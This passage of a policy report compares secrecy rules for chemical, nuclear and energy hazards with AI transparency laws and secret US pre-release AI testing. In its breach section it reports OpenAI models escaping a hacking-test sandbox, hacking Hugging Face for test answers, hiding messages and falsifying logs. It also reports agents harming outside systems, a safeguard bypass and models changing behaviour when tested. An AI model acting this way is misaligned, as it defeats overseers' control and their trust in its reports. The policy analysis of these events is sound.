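| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

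New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, whichever comes first. A company cannot gain time by delaying its formal decision. But New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so its shorter deadline applies to the same small set of events.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the regulator read more than the public can. Companies can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish only summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive material or details that would weaken a safeguard. California's law lacks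 this kind of tiered access. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### The trade-secret objection

Hattingh, a doctoral candidate in law at Yale, accepts that developers need to protect valuable secrets. He objects that the state bills put trade secrets ahead of the public's interest in safety in every case. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. Trade secrets could include a model's design, its training data, a failed experiment or the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability.

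A legitimate trade secret claim could defeat the purpose of a safety document. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test which rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Companies also have an incentive to make doubtful claims, because courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after a dispute, and the transparency laws provide no easy way to start one.

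Hattingh proposes barring trade-secret redactions if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. He would also require developers to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing from the company. He notes that federal law on hazardous chemicals already requires firms to defend trade-secret claims and lets members of the public petition to have them challenged.

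Hattingh considers the first change the more important because, if states let AI developers redact every trade secret now, the developers may be able to claim later that they had a right to expect secrecy. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted when the law guaranteed secrecy, but not data it submitted under a later law without that guarantee. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected cigarette ingredients without any explicit guarantee, because the government had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret.

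The legal argument is plausible, and the expectation he warned about may already be forming, since California and New York passed their laws without his exception. But the second change seems more urgent in practice, because his exception would apply only to trade secrets. A developer could cite cybersecurity instead, and nobody could check the claim.

Developers mostly answer that regulation has to be flexible. Anthropic wants "lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge", and warns that technical methods written into law may soon make no sense. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against dictating how companies test their models, but it doesn't answer Hattingh,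 since an official could review a redaction without telling the company which test to use.

Security grounds for redaction are easier to defend for some material, such as details of how companies protect unreleased model weights. SB 53 requires companies to describe these protections, and a complete description would help a thief. But a regulator could read it in confidence, so the risk of theft is a stronger reason to withhold it from the public than from the state.

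### Redactions and omissions in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks, but concludes that these have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. SB 53 requires a company to explain its redactions, but not gaps like these in what it wrote.

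The best evidence about actual redactions comes from Anthropic, which publishes more than the law requires. It wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and has a section on redactions. SB 53's redaction clause covers documents a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it may not apply to these voluntary reports.

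In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the unredacted version of a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report assessed the risk that the model would act against Anthropic's intentions and help cause a catastrophe. The public version left out five passages. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. Its review gives outsiders some assurance that the five passages did not conceal a much greater risk.

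METR then reviewed the part of a broader Anthropic risk report that covered the danger of AI automating scientific research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), there were no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to assess. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the full details of a survey of 16 employees. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

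The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met this threshold. Five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the published claim was inaccurate. METR also learned that the most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which could mean a 1% or a 49% chance.

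METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use. The wording of a staff survey seems unlikely to help an attacker, and readers needed it to judge the company's main argument. Focusing on redactions would miss this problem, because the information was never in the report.

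METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it hopes to remove the general veto in future.

Anthropic has also redacted an appendix from one of its risk reports. The contents page lists it only as "[Appendix redacted]", just before a section on the security of model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that another of the company's risk reports contains a redacted incident. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the reports but had not asked for one.

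Anthropic has also promised an independent review if a report on a "highly capable" model is "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the bar for "highly capable" is very high and that Anthropic itself decides whether a report is "significantly redacted".

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The test measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their closed environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and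 Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not catastrophic. The only remaining ground for a report was the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer.

The law excludes deception only when the developer designed the test to provoke it, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore overstates the exclusion. According to Mission Local, METR's later investigation found that the agents had left each other hidden messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The fourth category therefore arguably applied, if the behavior also showed a "materially increased catastrophic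 risk". The state evidently disagreed, and the answer depends heavily on how one reads that vague phrase.

The public learned about the breach from the two companies and from the outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregularities in May. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate, the questions on which OpenAI could most expect criticism. Limits like these do not count as redactions under the law.

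Wiener says that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

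California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. That could mean companies are obeying the law or that the state cannot detect violations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

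### Incidents that governments learned about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

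In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

SB 53 would probably not have led to an earlier warning in either case. Neither incident is known to have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the duty to report covers only models above the computing threshold. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer normally reports it to California and has no duty under the Act to tell the organization its model harmed. A shorter deadline would not solve the Philadelphia problem either, because the deadline would start only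 once the company had discovered the incident.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the SEC's delay procedure, since it never requires a developer to announce an incident to the public.

### Federal pre-emption

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of advanced AI. KPMG (2026) warned in August that the federal government might challenge or try to override some state laws under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's policy framework for AI. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none appeared to have displaced SB 53 by early December 2026.

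Some supporters of a national law do not want weaker rules. Anthropic wants Congress to require published frameworks and reports on each new model, much as California does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research center CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks among the states that have acted or proposed bills.

Both state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their own requirements. California may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting instead of its own rules, if the federal version is at least as strict. Federal testing of models before release would not qualify unless it came with such reporting requirements. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, while California could approve a federal system that doesn't send it any.

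## AI models: federal testing under an unpublished framework

California makes AI developers publish how they assess their models' risks. The federal government tests some of the same models before release but has kept its testing rules secret.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after developers built AI models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to a legal article on Mondaq, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the thinking of an administration that had resisted regulating AI.

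The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

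- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get early access partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, although many accounts suggest they come before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have a model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. The early access has a clear security purpose, because a power company or software maker can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals get the model.

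The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the order cites no statute that would allow such licensing. The order makes the test classified but does not say that the framework should be secret.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and can apply to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a lawsuit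 over the government's secrecy.

The government has not published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so most of what is known about its grounds comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, in which a user asked the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws in the demonstration it reviewed, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account without the government's evidence.

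Two weeks later Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick said, in a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Neither statement identifies a test that the models had failed in June and passed by July.

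OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to a news report cited in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

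Officials intervened in these releases before they had finished the framework. The interventions are therefore evidence of how the government acts without agreed rules, but they may be poor evidence of how the framework works.

### What the government has withheld

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one leaked detail, that the framework exempts open models. Anyone can download and modify such models, so their developers could not withdraw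 them as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

The table shows how little else is public. The number of organizations with early access and the report about the testing center come from *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) by Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance.

| Information | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Threshold for a covered model | It concerns cyber capabilities. The level is classified |
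| Tests | Classified |
| Text of the framework | It is seven pages long and dated July 31 |
| Trusted partners | There were roughly 100 in August. Their names and the selection criteria are unpublished |
| Test results | In June the administration reportedly told the government's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments |
| Grounds for decisions | Companies' statements and brief remarks by officials |

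Most of this information is new, so the public never had it, but the public did have the testing center's reports. If De Mooy's account is right, the government stopped publishing safety assessments just as it gained more influence over which models people could use.

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with four agencies for the framework and related records, but not for the classified tests or threshold. It sued the agencies on September 1. The government soon produced 132 pages, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the legal authority for it, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse for information about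 software flaws.

On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal became public in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the records, which run to 60 pages:

- **The framework.** The government claims that it is exempt as national security information (exemption 1), as information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information (exemption 3), and as internal advice or presidential communications (exemption 5).
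- **A draft executive order from May.** The government cites this seven-page draft as the record of its legal authority and withholds it under exemption 5.
- **Twenty-eight messages to AI companies.** These name trusted partners cleared for early access. The government says that the names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and adds exemption 4, for business information, to exemptions 1 and 3.

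The list includes no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms.

The claims for the framework look weaker than the claim for the customer lists. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information, and the White House official had called the framework unclassified. Agencies can sometimes classify a record later, so the claim may still be valid. In that case, officials discussed the framework with a group of companies before deciding its contents were too dangerous to release. That discussion also makes it harder to describe the finished document as internal advice. The office said it could not release even part of the framework, although the executive order had already outlined it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6.

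### The arguments over secrecy

The government has given only a brief defense. It says in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", but the public list of records contains no explanation of how.

There are several likely reasons for the secrecy. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. Hackers might also learn from the questions which kinds of attack officials fear most. A foreign spy agency could use a list of trusted partners to find out which organizations hold a powerful unreleased model, and some of those organizations may be easier to break into than the model's developer. Companies may also refuse to hand over unreleased models unless the government protects their secrets, which the order promises to do. Congress made a similar bargain with infrastructure companies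 in 2002.

These reasons support hiding the questions and perhaps the partners' names, but not how long a review can last, how the government chooses partners, whether a developer can appeal, or which law allows the government to act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the order for creating a government test that can measure when a model becomes dangerous. That is a good argument for a test, but publishing the procedure would not make the test less accurate.

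Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. It gives the example of a law that shields companies from liability when they share cybersecurity information. The law was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, so Congress had to consider renewing the law without knowing how the program worked. Similarly, after the Hugging Face breach in July, independent researchers could not tell whether the government's tests would detect such behavior.

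Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the system effectively a licensing regime, because a developer that watched Anthropic lose two models would hesitate to refuse the government's requests. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but worries that nobody could detect an abuse. For instance, the White House could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. Conner has no evidence that officials have done this, but outsiders would be unlikely to find any because the partners' names and the selection criteria are secret.

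Secrecy also affects people who depend on the models. Anthropic's customers discovered in June that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning, as De Mooy notes. The *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), by the head of Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for litigators, supports Protect Democracy's request for a court order to speed up release of the records. Foreign governments face uncertainty too. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its release, but nobody outside the process knows whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

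### Publishing the threshold and hiding the method

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits at which these controls apply but kept its methods of assessing the technology classified.

US export rules for encryption set a public limit without requiring the government to disclose how fast its agencies can break a code. For common types of encryption, one of the limits is a key length of 56 bits, or binary digits. Someone trying to guess a key may have to try every combination, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number. A company can count the bits in its own product's key and see whether the limit applies. The limit might hint at what the agencies can break, but it is common knowledge that longer keys are harder to guess.

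The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law and an earlier federal policy set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25. Developers can estimate a model's total before training begins. Publishing that total reveals no dangerous capability, because it doesn't measure what the model can do.

For the same reason, computation is a poor measure of danger. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of hacking skill each year. If a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach that level today, a model in two years would need only 5 × 10^25, half the California limit, and would escape review. De Mooy adds that developers can make a model more capable with further training that uses little computation. She would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, and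 would rely on classified tests to judge danger. Officials could set the threshold low and update it often, though they would then have to review more harmless models.

A Biden-era rule would have created a published export category for AI model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic a year later, the company had no such category to consult.

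A threshold based on what a model can do fits the order better, but the more specific it is, the more it may reveal to attackers. If officials announced that they review any model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, attackers would learn very little, because the order already specifies that the test concerns cyber capabilities. A threshold that mentioned taking over a particular controller used in water plants would reveal much more, because it would suggest that officials considered the controller vulnerable.

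Announcing that a particular model had crossed the threshold would also tell thieves it was worth stealing. But developers often reveal this themselves. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and OpenAI told the public it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The comparison with encryption also fails because a company can count the bits in its own key but can't run a secret test on its own model. Even with a published description of the threshold, a developer would depend on the NSA to say whether its model had crossed it. The order lets developers ask and lets officials share assessments "as appropriate", but a developer that disagreed with an assessment could not repeat the test.

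De Mooy would make up for this with procedural protections. Developers would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for security, and could appeal to another government authority. A model could go on sale when the review period ended unless officials cited a legal power to stop it. Similarly, a company must report a cyberattack unless the Attorney General approves a delay before the deadline. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. None of this would expose the test questions, and FERC already publishes how it defines the information it withholds.

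Even a general threshold would have let customers and other developers ask in June whether Fable had crossed it and, if so, why the government had not also acted against GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said had the same ability. Officials could have answered both questions without explaining how to get around Fable's safeguards.

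## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the six cases, someone decided that attackers would gain too much from information about a hazard. The table compares the resulting restrictions. The nuclear row covers only safeguards information, because the NRC withdrew emergency plans and flood studies under looser tests that kept changing.

| Case | What the public can't see | Who decides | Test | Does it expire? | Access instead of publication | Who can challenge it |
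|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Worst-case and alternative release scenarios (OCAs) | Congress, then the EPA and Justice Department by rule | None for each plant. The rule covers every OCA | No | Reading rooms, with ID and a limit of 10 plants a month plus local ones | Nobody, for a single plant. A critic would have to attack the rule |
| Nuclear plants | Details of how plants and materials are guarded | NRC | Release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage | No fixed date | Need to know, plus background checks | FOIA requesters, in court. Participants in hearings |
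| Energy infrastructure (CEII) | Engineering and vulnerability details | The company labels. FERC rules on requests | Useful to an attacker, and more than a general location | After five years, but stays non-public until an official removes the label | A copy, for people who show a need and sign a non-disclosure agreement | Requesters, through FERC's general counsel and then in court |
| Cyberattack delays | The announcement of a material attack | Attorney General | Announcement poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety | Yes, within about four months unless the SEC extends it | None until the company files | Nobody outside, since the delay is secret |
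| California's AI law (SB 53) | Redacted passages and incident reports | The developer redacts. The law exempts the reports | "Necessary to protect" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | No | Yearly anonymized totals of incidents | The state attorney general, by suing the developer |
| Federal AI testing | The framework, threshold, tests and partners | White House and NSA | None published, apart from the FOIA exemptions claimed | No known date | None for the public. Participating companies see the framework | FOIA requesters, in court |

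### Who has to make the effort

A company that wants to delay news of a cyberattack has to ask permission, give reasons and ask again a month later. In the other cases, most of the effort falls on the people who want the information. They must travel to a reading room, write a statement of need or go to court, and few people care enough about a hazard to do that. Thousands of people looked at chemical plants' plans when the plans were online, but the reading rooms get about one visit a month.

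Under most of the tests, officials consider what an attacker would gain from a document but not what the public would lose without it. FERC's Coordinator weighs need against sensitivity, but counts only the requester's need and not the interests of neighbors who have never heard of the document. The government weighed both sides for chemical data in 2000, but only once and for all plants together. Congress was stricter with the NRC, which must propose alternatives when it justifies a new restriction under 42 U.S.C. § 2167.

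People also need to know that something is being withheld before they can use a right to challenge secrecy. Anyone can find out that OCAs and CEII exist and ask for them by name. Residents of Erwin could not request a hearing about a uranium spill they had not heard of, and a shareholder can't object to a disclosure delay while it is in force. California's law falls in between, because a developer has to mark and explain its redactions but can leave a subject out of the document altogether.

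The government could make off-site consequence analyses (OCAs) easier to access without letting people copy them. EPA rules from 2000, still in force in August 2026, authorize the agency to build a central read-only database, but the agency still sends people to reading rooms.

The NRC and FERC both began by withholding technical details and ended up also withholding information about companies' conduct, such as the accident at Erwin and the names of utilities that had broken security rules.

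### Measuring attacks that did not happen

The harms of secrecy leave records, such as visitor counts, a missed hearing deadline or a penalty notice without a name. The benefit would be that somebody abandoned an attack or never thought of it, which leaves no record unless the would-be attacker explains it later. The EPA states in a 2025 filing posted on omb.report that identity checks at reading rooms significantly reduce the risk that visitors will try to use false identification. Counting the false documents found or the visitors turned away would be a simple first step in testing that claim.

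Counting successful attacks doesn't solve the problem, because most attempts fail or get stopped, as Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) points out. The evidence is poor even for measures that are easier to study than secrecy. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but attackers may have switched to bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking. Fortifying embassies did not appear to reduce attacks on them. *Dealing with uncertainty* (Van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) also reached mostly negative conclusions about how reliable the field's knowledge is.

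Displacement makes the effect of secrecy particularly hard to measure. If a terrorist can't find the most dangerous chemical plant in a database, he may attack a smaller one that he can see from the road, or a crowded station. Hiding the data would still have helped if the substitute attack killed fewer people, but a count of attacks would show no change.

Another approach is to ask how many attacks secrecy would have to prevent to justify the loss of safety. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* applies this approach to security budgets by calculating how many attacks a year would have to occur without any countermeasures to justify the spending. The same method works for hazard data, here with invented numbers. Suppose that publishing every plant's worst case would make plants safer and save one life a year, about 15% of the average yearly deaths from serious chemical accidents in the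 late 1990s. Suppose also that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Secrecy would then save as many lives as it lost if it prevented one attack every 1,000 years. If publication saved 10 lives a year, secrecy would have to prevent one attack every 100 years. Some analysts give deaths from terrorism twice the usual weight, which would change these intervals to 2,000 and 200 years.

No historical record can measure risks this small. Forty years without an attack on a chemical plant can't show whether to expect one every century or one every 1,000 years. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether secrecy is worthwhile without either misreading the evidence.

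The benefit of disclosure is also hard to prove, since nobody can point to a particular accident that publicity prevented. But accidents happen often enough for researchers to compare accident rates across plants and years, so better studies could do more to settle whether publicity prevents them.

The most direct evidence of a security benefit would be a captured plan or a confession showing that attackers had looked for restricted data and changed their plans when they couldn't get it. The government may have such evidence in classified files and could give a cleared auditor or a congressional committee a count of cases without describing them.

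An agency could also test a restriction by asking one team of security experts to choose targets using only public sources, giving another team the restricted documents as well, and comparing how long they took and how good their choices were. This would follow the advice in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts* (Jackson, 2007), which judges protective measures partly by the burdens they impose on terrorists and warns that terrorists adapt. If the first team did nearly as well with only an extra afternoon of work, the restriction would be hard to defend. The experiment would measure how much effort secrecy adds, but not how many real attackers would give up because of it.

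Attacks on software are frequent enough to study directly. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) examined Project Glasswing. In that project, Anthropic gave a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Published flaws carry a standard number and a date, and public catalogs list the ones attackers have used, so Mosk could compare 13 firms that had the model with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

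The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Each published flaw could have alerted attackers, but the number of flaws attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. Much of that drop is arithmetic, since the share halves if firms publish twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number. So the study shows that a large increase in disclosure did not lead to more attacks, but it is weaker evidence that attacks fell.

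Mosk acknowledges that Anthropic chose the firms, that Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, and that the data don't show whether users installed the fixes. The finding also concerns flaws that a company could repair, so it provides little evidence about lasting hazards such as a tank of chlorine.

### Where AI resembles these hazards

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) groups advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because the worst event in each could kill thousands of people within months. In AI, as in the older industries, a private company usually knows most about the danger, and a document that helps a critic may also help an attacker. But several differences affect how well the older rules would work for AI.

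A chemical plant endangers people in a known area around it, so officials could give those people more information than everyone else. A model that helps someone build a weapon could harm people on another continent, so no group of neighbors has a stronger claim to information than other people. There is also no address to check and no local emergency committee. Nobody has a particular reason to read the documents either, so scrutiny depends on journalists, researchers and rival companies.

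More than 11,000 facilities file chemical plans, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. This weakens the aggregation argument, because putting five companies' safety frameworks on one website saves an attacker very little work. An AI regulator would also have far fewer redacted documents to check than FERC, which said it received too many marked filings to review each one on arrival. But anonymity is harder to keep with so few developers. If California reports that an unnamed developer lost control of a model, readers may guess which one.

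**Foreign states.** Officials worried about foreign terrorists reading chemical data, but the adversaries in AI also include intelligence agencies. A sign-in sheet won't stop an agency that can recruit an employee or break into a company's network. Details of how a developer guards its model weights therefore need strong protection, but a rival state may learn little from a general statement about what a model can do that it can't learn by testing similar models. Restricting access by country can also weaken security. Mosk notes that firms without Mythos Preview were left with more undiscovered flaws in products used worldwide.

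**AI information ages in months.** A storage tank may stand for decades, and the security reasons for hiding its contents may last as long. Access to an AI model can widen within months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners in April 2026 and to roughly 150 more organizations in June. A five-year restriction like FERC's would outlast several generations of models. Delay also harms the public more with AI, because a safety report published a year late may describe a model that nobody uses.

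AI developers can sometimes fix a flaw before they disclose it, whereas nobody can move a nuclear plant away from a dam. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once, then publish what went wrong with less risk. This doesn't work for open models, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using the old version.

AI systems are also harder to inspect than the facilities of older industries. An inspector can weigh uranium or measure a tank, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nobody can physically count an AI system's capabilities, so copying the institutions of nuclear inspection would not make AI inspection as reliable. It also reports that advanced models can recognize safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and change their answers accordingly. A developer could publish every test result unredacted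 and still mislead readers if the model behaved differently during testing.

### The argument against security by obscurity

Computer security experts have long objected to "security by obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to use ciphers that would stay secure even if the enemy stole the design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this experience to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it somewhat harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because designers make mistakes, secrecy keeps outsiders from finding them, and owners may feel safer than they are.

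One example is anonymized data. Companies and public bodies once published film-viewing histories, census data and student records after removing people's names, and experts' doubts did little to stop them. Practice changed after researchers publicly showed that they could identify individuals in such data. This is a good argument for letting outsiders test safety claims, but it also shows the risk of publishing, since nobody could take the data back.

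Experts had long based their view on experience, with little formal analysis. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) supplies a mathematical model in which honest and criminal hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. They must spend resources to examine closed systems but not open ones. A hacker's chance of being the first to find a flaw depends on their skill relative to everyone else searching the same system. Criminals tend to gain more from a flaw than honest hackers do, because a stolen secret or a ransom is worth more than a reward for reporting it.

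For example, suppose an honest hacker and an equally skilled criminal can each examine two systems, which are identical except that the closed one takes 3 units of effort to examine. A flaw is worth 2 of those units to the honest hacker and 10 to the criminal.

- The honest hacker gains 2 by searching the open system alone. Competing with the criminal on the closed one would bring half of 2, minus 3, a loss of 2.
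- The criminal gains 10 − 3 = 7 by searching the closed system alone, but only half of 10, or 5, by competing on the open one.

So honest hackers find and report flaws in open systems, but secrecy drives them away from closed ones, where criminals find the flaws and use them.

But if the closed system cost 6 to examine, the criminal would gain only 4 there and would do better on the open one. Strong enough secrecy works in this two-person example, so Park and Park's general result requires a substantial number of hackers. When many hackers attack the open systems, each is less likely to succeed there, and those who expect the largest rewards move to the closed ones. Mosk found a similar effect of competition in practice. Once the Glasswing firms had Mythos Preview, outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times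 as many in other companies' software.

The model shows who is likely to find a flaw first. An honest person finding it first improves security only if the owner then fixes it, and Park and Park leave the repair out of their analysis. They note that developers are already struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI tools find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that the software running critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, and that many viruses still have no cure. An honest scientist who is first to discover a dangerous biological method can't fix the vulnerability by sending everyone a patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it.

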